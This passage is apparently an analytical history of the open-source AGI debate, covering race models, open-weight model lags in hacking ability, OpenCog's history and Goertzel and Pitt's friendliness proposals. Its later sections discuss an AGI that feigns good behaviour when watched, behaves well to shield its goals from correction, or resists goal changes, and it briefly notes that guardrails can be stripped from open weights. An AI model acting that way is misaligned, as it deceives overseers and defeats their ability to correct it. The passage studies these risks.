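- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

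If *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by taking more risk. If *µ* is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable one by taking more risk. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would do better by changing only its own choice. They did this for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

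If two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 know nothing about capabilities, both choose complete safety. If one team cut its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning would rise by *ε*/2. Since winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, this would raise its expected payoff by *ε*/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the extra risk of *ε* in those wins would lower its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The two effects cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

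If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A weak team has little to lose by taking risks because it would seldom win otherwise. The more capable team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it with a level just below 0.3. The other team would prefer that nearly 30% chance of success to losing, so the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2. To catch up, the other team would have to cut its level to zero, which would guarantee a disaster. The average risk of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%.

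Knowing more can therefore make a race more dangerous. If two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4, the risk is 20% when each knows only its own capability and 80% when both numbers are public. If the capabilities are 1.6 and 0.4, making them public reduces the risk from 20% to zero, because the leader can see that it is far enough ahead to be completely safe. But small gaps are more common than large ones, so in this example making capabilities public does more harm than good on average.

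The formulas give these risks of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | *µ* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With lower enmity, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own, as the third row shows. Complete ignorance, in which teams don't know even their own capabilities, is never worse than either. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this condition, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it.

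The information result concerns knowing a rival's capability, not having its code, so it is not directly an argument against open source. In the model, publishing code would bring the teams' capabilities closer together, much like a smaller *µ*, and might let more teams enter the race. Both raise the risk in most cases. But Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to build trust, which lowers *e*.

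When all capabilities are public, the risk for a given number of teams depends only on the ratio of differences in capability (*µ*) to enmity (*e*). In the table, halving *µ* raises the risk from 42% to 67%, and halving *e* as well brings it back to 42%. In this version of the model, open code makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces differences in capability. That condition is hard to meet, because downloading the code can remove most of a rival's disadvantage.

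The model leaves out Hibbard's main reason for openness. In the model, a team can become safer only by falling back in the race, but a reader who reports a flaw might make an AI safer with almost no delay. The model also leaves out Dr. Amoral, because every team in it understands the danger exactly and still takes the risk.

### Openness about what?

In his 2017 paper, Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately, because a project can publish some things and withhold others. He judged each by its effect on the problem of making an AI do what its designers intend and the problem of getting its owners to use it for the common good.

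He was most worried about publishing source code and scientific results near the end of the race. The leading team might then be unable to pause for safety work without losing its lead, or to use a safe design that performed worse, for example one that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe AI. He counted it in favour of openness that a small group would be less likely to monopolise the benefits, but he thought openness would probably increase the risk of catastrophe overall.

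In Bostrom's analysis, the harm from publishing depends on timing. If advanced AI is far off, anything a team publishes today will probably have spread widely anyway by the time such AI is built, so publishing it does little harm. A project could therefore start open and close later. But Bostrom noted that a project that keeps this option cannot credibly promise to share the final result, and such a promise is one of the main reasons to want openness.

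He thought openness about safety methods was "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. Builders can measure what their AI can do, but they get less objective feedback on whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety. Outside criticism should therefore help safety research more than capabilities research. In practice the two are hard to separate, since a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

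Bostrom also welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance, because it builds trust and helps projects whose aims many people share. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. It would help society prepare and help governments see when to step in, but it might intensify the race, as in his model with Armstrong and Shulman.

People disagree about openness partly because they differ on whose interests count. Bostrom pointed out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If a superintelligence could greatly reduce the death rate, people who care mainly about those alive today have a strong reason to want it soon, and openness may speed it up. People who give future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe.

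Daniel Kokotajlo drew a similar distinction in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He had once thought of openness as a single scale from secrecy to published weights. Now he wanted the public to know what the latest systems could do and to be able to criticise the people in charge of them. He wanted scientists to be able to do safety research on the latest models, but he did not want terrorists to have the weights. He had also believed that the best protection was for good people to build AGI first, but had come to think that even they would be tempted to abuse their power, a point Hibbard had made in 2008.

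### Open-weight models in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models, which are freely available, had trailed the best closed systems by an average of four months on its general index. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

The gap is wider in computer hacking, where misuse is an obvious concern. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

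These figures indicate how long a closed developer can expect to keep a new ability from the general public, which is about as long as the safety work takes in Bostrom's example. They are not quite the careful team's *L*, because an open-weight developer may be careful and a closed one careless. The leading closed developers also compete with each other, and the gaps between them are often much smaller.

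A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for abuse, block a user or repair a safeguard. It loses these powers once others have downloaded a model's weights. Semafor notes that users can remove the guardrails of open-weight models. Aguirre (2025) argued in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* that any guardrails on AGI would likewise be "as good as gone" once it was widely released, whether deliberately or through a breach. A developer would therefore be unwise to publish a dangerous model and rely on its training to refuse bad requests.

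There is less evidence about actual misuse. According to *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2025 International AI Safety Report discussed AI-assisted hacking in largely hypothetical terms, but the 2026 edition described real incidents, such as state-level actors using AI for partly autonomous attacks. These incidents do not show that open weights were to blame. They also fit Goertzel and Pitt's observation fairly well, because the attackers were states, which have skilled engineers, rather than terrorist groups. It is unclear how long that skill will be necessary.

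In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally because of its hacking ability. At first it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model did significantly better than its predecessors in simulated multi-step attacks.

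Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of hacking tests, and that releasing GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a large jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear how much the model had improved the discovery of flaws in practice, because the selected organisations had reported many more than before, but spending on the search had also risen sharply.

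If the six-to-seven-month lag in hacking also applied to Mythos Preview, people could have downloaded a comparable model by October or November 2026. The selected organisations would have had until then to repair their software, but only because Anthropic had not released the weights.

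## What happened when an open-source AGI project was tried?

OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that started in 2008, is the closest the original dispute over openness came to an experiment. Goertzel, who had spent several years running a closed project, put its code on the internet and asked for help with it. The Singularity Institute paid part of OpenCog's cost.

### From Novamente to open source

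In 2004 Novamente shared its ideas but not its code, much as the Institute had in 2001. The book Goertzel was writing about the design had grown into three by the end of the year, but the program belonged to the company.

Goertzel's political views were more open than his licence. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) asked how people should manage a "Transcension", his word for a fundamental change in life and mind caused by technology, whether sudden or slow. He argued that it would be much more likely to succeed if more people accepted it, so researchers should look for a version that most people could live with, such as one that tried to let people go on living ordinary human lives if they wished.

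But he did not think anybody could guarantee this. Researchers could lie about it, persuade people that the rewards were worth the risk, or go ahead against most people's will. Goertzel chose persuasion, and was fairly hopeful it would work because people have eventually accepted nearly every new technology.

Goertzel wanted researchers to start with AIs below the human level and learn from them how self-modifying systems behave. They would then present their findings to everybody and try to educate as many people as possible to judge them. If the findings were alarming, the next step would be to build an AI guardian, stable and only somewhat smarter than people, to keep anyone from developing dangerous technology. Otherwise, researchers would move on to self-improving AGIs. Goertzel did not want one person or a tiny research team to choose the ethical principle behind this plan. He was not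 sure that the American-style democratic process Hibbard preferred was the best alternative, and left the question for another essay.

This argument supports sharing the results and the decision, but it is compatible with keeping the code private, as Goertzel did at the time. Hibbard would also have recognised that an educated public might disapprove of a group building AGI but have no obvious way to stop it. Goertzel himself thought a small group could build an AGI and transform the world even if most people were confused or hostile, and that some power bloc would probably build the guardian for its own purposes.

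Novamente's more immediate problem was money. On 21 December 2004 David Hart, who worked with Goertzel on the project's nonprofit arm, announced an appeal for $80,000 to fund one milestone by the end of 2005: a version of Novamente that controlled a body in a simulated world and talked to others there. The next day, Goertzel (2004) explained in *Artificial General Intelligence Research* that the company had relied on a little research funding and on businesses that used parts of Novamente for narrow tasks. He said this was not the right way to build a thinking machine.

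Goertzel wanted a small group of programmers and scientists to work on AGI full-time. Once the system did something exciting, he expected to find research money easily and pay a first-rate team. The appeal also asked for volunteers, but it was still essentially a plan for a better-funded closed project. Yudkowsky had thought in 2001 that volunteers would not join an AI project without a program that did something impressive, and Goertzel was having the same trouble with investors.

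By 2008 Goertzel had released part of the code. Circumstances seem to have had a lot to do with the change. In an interview with Dambrot (2011), *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, he said that, as a purely technical matter, he and five or ten others could build an AGI if they were locked in a basement and coded all day. He said this was not happening because the project was recruiting programmers around the world and was funded mostly by commercial applications. He evidently did not believe that AGI needed a large number of developers, but he could not afford to have a small team work on nothing else.

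### The software

OpenCog's wiki described the project as a common platform on which researchers and programmers could build and share AI programs. Its long-term goal was to speed up the development of beneficial AGI, including tools and protocols for safety.

The core of the platform is the AtomSpace, which stores knowledge as a graph. One point might stand for "cat" and another for "animal", with a link between them to record that cats are animals. Numbers attached to the link express how strongly it holds and how much evidence there is for it. A second program, the CogServer, schedules the learning and reasoning methods that work on this graph.

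One of these methods, PLN, does probabilistic logic. If the graph records that Tom is probably a cat, PLN can add that Tom is probably an animal and give the new statement its own numbers. Another, MOSES, searches for short programs that accomplish a task. It produces many candidates and builds new ones from those that do best. A separate program, RelEx, processes English sentences so that the others can use them. Since the methods share one store, each can in principle use what another has found.

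This structure suits open source rather well because a volunteer could improve MOSES without knowing much about PLN. That partly answers Yudkowsky's objection that only a tightly knit team could build an AI. But Goertzel expected general intelligence to come from the methods working together, so somebody still had to understand the whole. In 2004, readers of his drafts had complained that Novamente had too many parts to coordinate. He agreed that it was complicated, but said he had not found a simpler design that looked workable.

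### The Singularity Institute as a founder

In January 2008 the Institute began paying Gustavo Gama to work on OpenCog full-time and Joel Pitt part-time. Novamente contributed the original code and most of the staff. That summer Google paid eleven students to write free software for the project. In October about 30 people came to a developers' meeting at the Computer History Museum in California, some of them drawn by the Institute's Singularity Summit. Hart and Goertzel's paper on OpenCog appears directly before Hibbard's *Open Source AI* in that year's conference volume, according to the computer-science bibliography dblp.

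The Institute had little money to give. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's examination of the Institute's tax filings, found that three donors had supplied $323,000 in 2007. From 2002 to 2009, the Institute spent more than it took in only in 2008. In 2009 it reported a theft of almost $119,000.

Goertzel was also the Institute's Director of Research, though he and the Institute were less closely tied than the title suggests. In his October 2010 essay on the "Scary Idea", he recalled that he took the title while the Institute was helping to fund OpenCog, and that he never directed any of the Institute's other research. Hibbard dated the appointment to early 2007, so Goertzel may have held the title for about a year before the Institute paid its first OpenCog developer.

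By Goertzel's account, the relationship "diminished substantially" when Tyler Emerson handed leadership of the Institute to Michael Vassar. The Institute then decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up the title of Director of Research. The separation was gradual. OpenCog's wiki still listed the Institute as a major source of funding in March 2009, and the Summit programme that October still listed Goertzel as Director of Research. By October 2010 he was an adviser. He described this as ordinary for a small organisation and said the Institute had been good to him.

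Someone from the Institute wrote less warmly on LessWrong that Goertzel had never received a salary from it and had long opposed its ideas. The commenter added that Emerson had merely once thought it would be good to fund one of Goertzel's projects. Another comment from the Institute's side listed OpenCog among its attempts to look more credible. According to that comment, potential supporters had said they would not back an organisation that developed no code, but little changed after the Institute backed OpenCog in response.

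These remarks date from after the separation and may be unfair to Emerson, who presumably had his own reasons. But they make it harder to interpret the Institute's funding as a sign that it had changed its mind about open-source AGI. Yudkowsky's 2001 objections concerned the Institute's own AI, and there is no sign that the people who held them had dropped them when the Institute funded someone else's.

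### The "Scary Idea"

In 2010, the Institute's sympathisers attacked OpenCog on Goertzel's blog. Several told him that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone, and one compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust. Others sent him similar messages privately. He wrote the essay after several people asked him to answer the Institute's position directly.

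Goertzel said he had never seen a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together himself using much the same premises as the Institute's case for a careful team.

He found it reasonably plausible that most possible minds would be unfriendly, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sympathy for other minds. He doubted that an AGI with roughly human values would quickly lose them, because he thought human values were fairly robust, having changed a great deal over time and already taking many forms. He was also unconvinced that a hard takeoff without a provably Friendly design would very probably end badly. He thought the outcome would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early systems.

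Goertzel wrote that anyone who accepted the Scary Idea should neither work on practical AGI nor publish papers on how to build it. His own proposal, close to the one he had made in 2004, was for researchers to build artificial toddlers, game characters and household robots, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and work out a theory. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He wanted the work to proceed "carefully and openly".

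Some replies on LessWrong raised a problem for this plan. One commenter, going further than Goertzel, argued that a very intelligent AI would need empathy because it would lose too much by refusing to cooperate with people. Others cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade, because nobody can do everything at once. A critic answered that a superintelligence might have a third option besides trading with people or ignoring them, which was to take them apart and make something more useful from the material. Another said that dealing with slow-thinking humans might take more effort than doing the job itself.

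If the critics are right, an early AGI could behave well because it needs people, and stop behaving well once it doesn't. Thousands of outsiders could watch it for years and all wrongly conclude that its good behaviour would last. Goertzel hoped for a theory that explained the behaviour, and such a theory might predict the change. But household robots and game characters would give researchers little direct evidence about a machine that no longer needs people.

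Another reader was pessimistic about the collective decision, arguing that political parties already care more about campaign funds than about issues, and that companies chase money without creating anything of value. People fail to stop these organisations even though none of them is as intelligent as an educated person, so the reader doubted that people could curb a superhuman AI. Someone else replied that the same political and cultural systems had left people better off than they were a hundred years ago. That is true, but people had those hundred years, and many chances, to correct their mistakes.

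Working in the open also increases the danger that worried Goertzel more, which was that nasty people would get hold of early AGIs. With OpenCog, they would only have had to download the code. Goertzel added that such people might rush on to build a superhuman AI that did harm by itself. He said society would have to think hard about this and protect against it, but did not say how.

### Did the readers come?

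OpenCog had much more trouble attracting helpful strangers than it had with dangerous ones. In October 2008 Cassio Pennachin, Goertzel's old colleague, invited anyone on the project's main mailing list who wanted a long argument about managing the code to join the developers' list. A contributor replied, in the thread *staging and main*, that the developers' list was closed and that he was on it only because he had tried to add some code. He had broken something in the process, and Linas Vepstas, one of the main developers, had been rude to him about it, though the contributor came to think that Vepstas had a point.

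In 2011, a programmer called Louie made a harsher complaint on LessWrong. He wrote that OpenCog was missing huge components that belonged to Novamente, and that nobody could compile or run what was left. He accused Goertzel of holding the missing parts back until someone paid for them. One of OpenCog's leaders called the accusations spurious. He said the team had released all the major features as it cleaned them up in 2008 and 2009, and that the wiki explained how to compile the code. Another developer said OpenCog needed no proprietary additions and was better than the Novamente code it came from.

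Louie was describing a copy he had downloaded in November 2009. He remembered reading notes in the code that pieces were missing because Novamente had not released them yet. The OpenCog leader conceded that Novamente had some interesting features that OpenCog lacked. He said programmers had written them in a hurry for commercial contracts, and that rewriting them was easier than cleaning them up. The code was probably incomplete when Louie tried it, but there is no good evidence that anyone was withholding code as leverage.

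Louie's next decision is more relevant to the many-eyes argument. He considered writing to the mailing list but decided against it, because he expected condescending answers and thought he would have to get into the inner circle before he could contribute. The OpenCog leader said the team usually did help people who wrote in. He may well have been right, but the many-eyes argument depends on readers reporting bugs, and those who give up without writing in don't report any.

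OpenCog also had few paid developers. Around 2010 Goertzel got joint funding from the Hong Kong government and Novamente for a handful of people to work full-time for two years on a project at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Some graduate students at Xiamen University were using OpenCog to control a robot. One developer said everyone else could contribute only through loosely related contracts, which did not always help OpenCog itself.

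The Hong Kong team wanted to put an OpenCog character into a video game set in a world of blocks modelled on *Minecraft*. Goertzel hoped that a game company would then release it and that potentially millions of players would teach the AI. Unlike the crowd in Linus's law, most of these players would never look at the code, though they could notice when the character behaved oddly.

In October 2017, nearly ten years after OpenCog began, its code still had not attracted many readers. Waser, a professional developer with more than 37 years' experience, had followed the project's mailing list for years when he wrote *Contributing to OpenCog* (2017). He thought the public code was broken more often than not, and he found the number of components daunting. Having to repair the program before he could study it put him off entirely.

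Vepstas replied that the code had broken about a dozen times in ten years, never for more than a day or two, and that the problems on the list were users' own errors. He thought the only realistic audience was developers who knew a lot about AI. Goertzel was more conciliatory. He admitted that a close group had used OpenCog for its own applications and had tolerated some mess as long as those worked. He wrote that nobody had been managing it as a general open-source project or in a way that would foster a community of developers. The core team wanted one but was always swamped with other work, and there had been no money for a project manager.

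EncycloReader's copy of the Wikipedia article on OpenCog gives a more favourable account, crediting the open-source community with many contributions since the project joined Google's student programme. The two accounts are compatible because outsiders can write many useful pieces of a program without anyone outside the core group examining the whole, and safety would depend on the whole. Vepstas's remark also suggests that even a well-run AGI project may have few readers able to judge it.

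Raymond's own examples suggest another reason for the shortage. Programmers helped with Linux and fetchmail largely because they used them every day and wanted them to work. Hardly anyone needed OpenCog in that way, so most people had no particular reason to read its code, even though it was public.

### Hyperon, and the question of misuse

Goertzel had hoped for a positive Singularity by about 2016. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and at the 2009 Summit he said that seven years were left, according to The New Atlantis (2009). His forecast depended on people really trying, and he could reasonably say that they had not, at least with his design.

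Developers did find uses for OpenCog. It controlled a virtual dog that learned tricks, and later some Hanson Robotics robots, including one that demonstrated meditation techniques. Goertzel and his colleagues eventually began to rewrite the system as OpenCog Hyperon, which is also open source. Hyperon still uses a shared graph of knowledge and adds a new programming language, MeTTa, for the methods that work on it.

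Neither OpenCog nor Hyperon had become an AGI by 2026. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a newsletter online by May of that year, Goertzel still thought that AGI needed a different architecture from transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. He allowed that they might be a key component of an AGI, but did not think they could be the main one.

No one is known to have used OpenCog to cause serious harm. This is weak evidence that open AGI is safe, because anyone who downloaded the code in 2011 got a framework that was hard to install and a virtual dog that could learn tricks. OpenCog's failure to become an AGI does not refute the commenters who feared it would kill everyone, because they were talking about what would happen if it succeeded. Nor does it refute Goertzel, who expected early systems to be fairly harmless and to teach researchers something about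 later ones.

It would also be unfair to blame the slow progress on openness. Novamente, which was closed, had much the same leader and design, and it was short of money too. A fair comparison would need an open project and a closed one with similar funds, and neither Goertzel nor the Institute ever had enough for one good attempt.

OpenCog provides some evidence about the first step in Hibbard's argument, that capable people will inspect an open design. Few did in the early years, when mistakes in the program could do little damage. More would probably have done so if the program had begun to do remarkable things, since they would have had a reason to use it. But a more capable OpenCog would also have attracted malicious and careless builders, who could have downloaded it as soon as the inspectors could.

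## How did Goertzel and Pitt propose to design and teach a friendly open-source AGI?

Goertzel and Pitt were working on OpenCog when they published *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* in February 2012. Sympathisers of the Singularity Institute had been telling Goertzel that nobody should build an AGI without a proof that it would be friendly. He and Pitt doubted that anyone would ever produce such a proof, and they intended to keep working on AGI, so they looked for ways to make an AGI more likely to be friendly.

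Goertzel and Pitt wrote that strong certainty about beings far more intelligent than ourselves seemed implausible, though they would love to be wrong. They aimed for an AGI "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly", which makes sense only if the outcome is still open. They did not share the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's view that a vastly superhuman mind would almost certainly care as little about people as people care about less intelligent creatures. Nor did they share the view that greater intelligence would bring greater cooperation more or less automatically. They also thought nobody could estimate how much their proposals would help.

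"More likely than not" is an alarming standard when everybody's life may depend on the result. Going ahead on such odds would be reckless if people could wait for a better theory. But if somebody else is going to build an AGI with worse odds of a good outcome, even a modest improvement matters a great deal, and Goertzel and Pitt thought governments were very unlikely to stop the technology.

Four of the nine proposals concern how the AGI is designed and taught, and the other five are mostly about the society around it and the timetable for developing it.

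### Ethical knowledge in six kinds of memory

Goertzel and Pitt wanted to give an AGI the capacity for the full range of human ethical understanding. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory, such as remembering one's first day at school, knowing the boiling point of water, and knowing how to ride a bicycle. Goertzel and Pitt matched six kinds of memory with six ethical abilities and described how OpenCog could support each, mostly through the AtomSpace, its shared graph of knowledge.

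| Memory | Ethical ability | Place in OpenCog |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (past events) | Judging a situation by similar ones in the past | Records of ethical scenarios in which a teacher gave feedback |
| Sensorimotor (perception and movement) | Feeling what another person feels | A perceptual interface that brings another agent's emotional state to the system's attention |
| Declarative (facts and statements) | Reasoning about right and wrong | Ethical statements in the AtomSpace, which programmers supply or the system extracts from past episodes |
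| Procedural (skills) | Doing right out of habit | Small programs that worked in similar ethical situations and guide the writing of new ones |
| Attentional (what to notice) | Noticing that a situation raises an ethical question | Networks that record which knowledge has mattered before |
| Intentional (goals) | Managing one's own goals, such as deciding when an end justifies the means | Explicit goals as logical statements, and implicit ones as patterns of habitual activity |

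Goertzel and Pitt argued that an ethically mature mind balances all six. An AGI with only rules would do badly in cases the rules did not cover, and one with only remembered examples would do badly in situations unlike any of them. The attentional networks fade slowly, so they might also add some protection if the AGI learned good behaviour first, since they might resist being replaced by unethical ones.

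All this would help an AGI understand ethics, but a good swindler also understands what other people feel and consider fair. Most people find it unpleasant to see someone in pain, which gives them a motive to help. The interface Goertzel and Pitt described would make OpenCog notice another agent's distress, but what it did next would depend on its goals. The six kinds of memory therefore seem necessary for a friendly AGI, but not enough to make it friendly.

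Anyone could look up the ethical statements that programmers had put into the AtomSpace and object to a particular one. Outsiders would find it much harder to read the system's habits and patterns of attention, which would come from experience.

### Teaching by stages

An AGI with the right kinds of memory still has to learn what to store in them. Goertzel and Pitt thought human values were too complex for programmers to write down, and wanted people to teach these values to the AGI in an order that suited its development.

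They took the order from a theory that Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj had presented at the first AGI conference in 2008, which combines the work of two psychologists. Lawrence Kohlberg described how people's reasoning about justice develops. As the education writer Stephen Downes notes, it was criticism of Kohlberg's model that led Carol Gilligan to develop an alternative approach based on care and relationships. Goertzel and Bugaj thought a mind needed both to grow up, and they described four stages:

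- At the pre-ethical stage, the mind shows some empathy, but erratically, and has no consistent regard for what others want or feel.
- At the conventional stage, it understands the Golden Rule, fairness, and law and order. It feels empathy more reliably, especially for those who resemble it.
- At the mature stage, it applies abstract principles and uses reason to extend its empathy to unfamiliar people, or to decide when not to act on it.
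- At the enlightened stage, it has compassion for all sentient beings, accepts that moral certainty is an illusion, and is open to changing even its deepest beliefs.

An AGI that had not yet learned to share would gain little from a lecture on justice. It could store the statements but would have trouble connecting them with anything it had seen or done. Bugaj and Goertzel generalized this point in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, arguing that nobody should expect an agent to follow an ethical principle unless it has met many examples of the principle in action.

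Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach OpenCog characters in a shared game world. In a lesson on sharing, for example, an OpenCog character might keep the twenty blocks it has collected while another player's character has none and cannot build a shelter before dark. The teacher would then disapprove and explain that the other player now has nowhere to go.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted teachers to communicate in six ways, one for each kind of memory. Besides using words, the teacher could point at the character outside in the dark, make a picture showing what it is like to be stuck there, or act out a scene with the two characters' places swapped. She could also hand over some of her own blocks as an example for the AI to follow, and tell it what she was trying to achieve by doing so.

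The OpenCog character stores the episode and the teacher's reaction. After many similar episodes with blocks, tools and food, it can look for what they have in common, and might form a general rule that one should give things to players who need them more. PLN, OpenCog's probabilistic reasoning method, could then apply this rule to a situation the teacher never set up. Later lessons would be more complicated, perhaps involving a player who asks for blocks every day and never gathers any. After some experience of such cases, the character would be ready to talk about fairness in the abstract. The teaching would begin separately in each game world and each robot body, so that the AGI could eventually work out which parts of a lesson applied everywhere.

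The teachers would also have to behave well. Bugaj and Goertzel expected early AGIs to learn largely by imitation, as children do, and feared that they would pick up greed, cliquishness and hypocrisy from the people around them. Partly for this reason, they thought people should treat AGIs as they would like to be treated themselves. They objected to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must obey humans as a call for slavery. Goertzel and Pitt added that a teacher's apparent inconsistency could sometimes be useful. For example, if a teacher who preaches generosity refuses to give blocks to a vandal, the AGI can ask why and learn something subtler than the original rule.

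A project can choose a few good teachers and watch how they behave, but it can hardly do that with everyone who plays a popular online game. Letting the public teach the AGI would give it much wider experience, but some of that would come from people who enjoy teaching it to misbehave.

### Would good behaviour show good goals?

At the start of this teaching, OpenCog's goal system would be biased towards seeking the teacher's approval. An AGI that cared about the other player and one that wanted only approval would both learn to hand over the blocks. The teacher could not tell them apart until she left or the AGI found an easier way to please her.

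In the comments on the second part of Muehlhauser's dialogue with Goertzel, one reader pointed out that a machine gets information about the world only through its sensors, so it is hard to give it a goal about the world itself. A machine meant to make paperclips might treat its goal as met after putting one paperclip in a box of mirrors. Similarly, an AGI that learned from a teacher's reactions might learn to appear generous whenever the teacher was watching.

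Children also want approval, and many grow up to care about other people for their own sake. But children start with a human body and instincts, which Goertzel and Pitt themselves thought were the roots of human empathy. An AGI might go through the same lessons without the inherited tendencies that make those lessons work on a child.

A more capable AGI might also consider how the lessons were changing it. If it realised that its teacher would try to correct any goal she disliked, it might behave well to protect its goals. The teacher would then mistake its good behaviour for evidence that the lessons had worked.

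If the project published the trained AGI as well as its code, outsiders could test copies of it in situations its teachers had not thought of, including some in which nobody seemed to be watching. A clever enough AGI might still recognise many of these as tests.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel said he had a strong intuition that an OpenCog with human-level intelligence would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. He acknowledged that he could fully argue only that it "might".

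### Stable top goals

Goertzel and Pitt followed the human example closely in designing an AGI's memory and teaching, but departed from it in motivation. People adopt and drop goals, pursue several that conflict, and often act without any obvious goal. They can also be wrong about which goal they are pursuing. Goertzel and Pitt concluded that a human "goal" is a convenient description of behaviour, and they wanted an AGI's goals to be more definite.

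Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that the human brain, within a society, is known to support at least moderately ethical behaviour, while a new design is not. But they argued that people are often not consistently ethical and tend to abuse great power when unsupervised, so giving human motives to a much more capable machine could be very risky.

They also doubted that human motives would work the same way outside a human body. They thought people learn empathy partly through physical contact with their parents in infancy and through the ability to breathe in time with those around them. A video-game character has no infancy and does not breathe, so a copy of human motivation in such a character would also be a new and untested design.

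This answer makes the two options more equal but does not show that explicit goals are safer. The clearest advantage of explicit goals, especially in an open project, is that people can read and debate them. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that an AGI might not pursue the goals in its goal system, because other processes could sometimes push its behaviour the opposite way.

In Goertzel and Pitt's design, the builders give the AGI one or more top goals. The AGI then works out subgoals, perhaps with some help from teachers or programmers, and spends a significant share of its activity on them. For example, a game character whose top goal was the welfare of a village might decide that everyone needed a shelter and that it should therefore collect wood. If the wood ran out, it could switch to stone without changing its top goal. The rest of the AGI's activity could be spontaneous, as in OpenCog, though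 it might first check that a spontaneous action was unlikely to harm its goals.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted the AGI's top goals to be relatively stable, and they preferred to embed each one in a network of related concepts. The goal of helping people, for example, might be connected with ideas about need, harm, gratitude and fairness. If the goal itself were removed, these ideas might continue to influence the AGI in much the same way, though Goertzel and Pitt noted that this could depend a lot on the architecture. By contrast, a goal that consists only of keeping a number above a threshold, such as the energy a character has left, is simplistic and has little connection with the rest of the mind. One of the top goals would be to better understand the others and how they relate to each other, so that the AGI could balance conflicting goals instead of swinging between them.

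The agents that OpenCog's developers were testing had much simpler motives, drawn from a theory by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. They needed energy, and they had demands for certainty, which encouraged them to explore, and for affiliation, which made them seek the company and attention of others. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that the team had not chosen these social motives specifically to promote friendliness, and that it was mainly trying to understand how the demands interacted. Such experiments could show whether a set of drives worked together, but they could reveal little about friendliness, since an agent that wants company and attention may be either a good companion or a nuisance.

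### Would a stable goal system preserve a mistake?

A bad goal would probably also be hard to remove, since whatever protects a good goal from removal protects a bad one too. Suppose the builders tell an AGI to make people express satisfaction, and years later find that it has become an expert flatterer. They can rewrite the goal, but by then the AGI has many connected ideas about praise and how to get it, which may keep pushing it towards flattery.

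The AGI might also resist the change. In the second part of the dialogue, Muehlhauser argued that an intelligent system has a reason to preserve its final goals, whatever they are, because it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. A commenter on the first part thought an AI's goals might be changeable at first and then become fixed during a hard takeoff, when the AI came to understand its own workings. Any mistake in the goals at that point would be permanent.

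Goertzel did not expect superintelligences to keep really stupid goals, such as reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse (Muehlhauser and Goertzel). He suspected that no real intelligence could be driven entirely by explicit goals, because pursuing them takes too much computation, and that intelligent systems would naturally drift away from some goals and towards others. He acknowledged that he had no rigorous argument for this.

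If Goertzel was right that an AGI can drift away from a stupid goal, it can presumably drift away from a kind one too, unless something makes kind goals more durable. Even if some goals are out of harmony with the rest of the universe, as Goertzel intuited, human welfare might not be among the goals that last.

The theory of stages causes a similar difficulty. A mind at the enlightened stage is open to changing its deepest ethical beliefs, while the proposal on goals is meant to keep the deepest goals mostly unchanged. The phrase "relatively stable" leaves some room for both, but Goertzel and Pitt gave no test for telling whether a particular change was moral growth or the beginning of a disaster.

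### Goertzel's designs for keeping a goal

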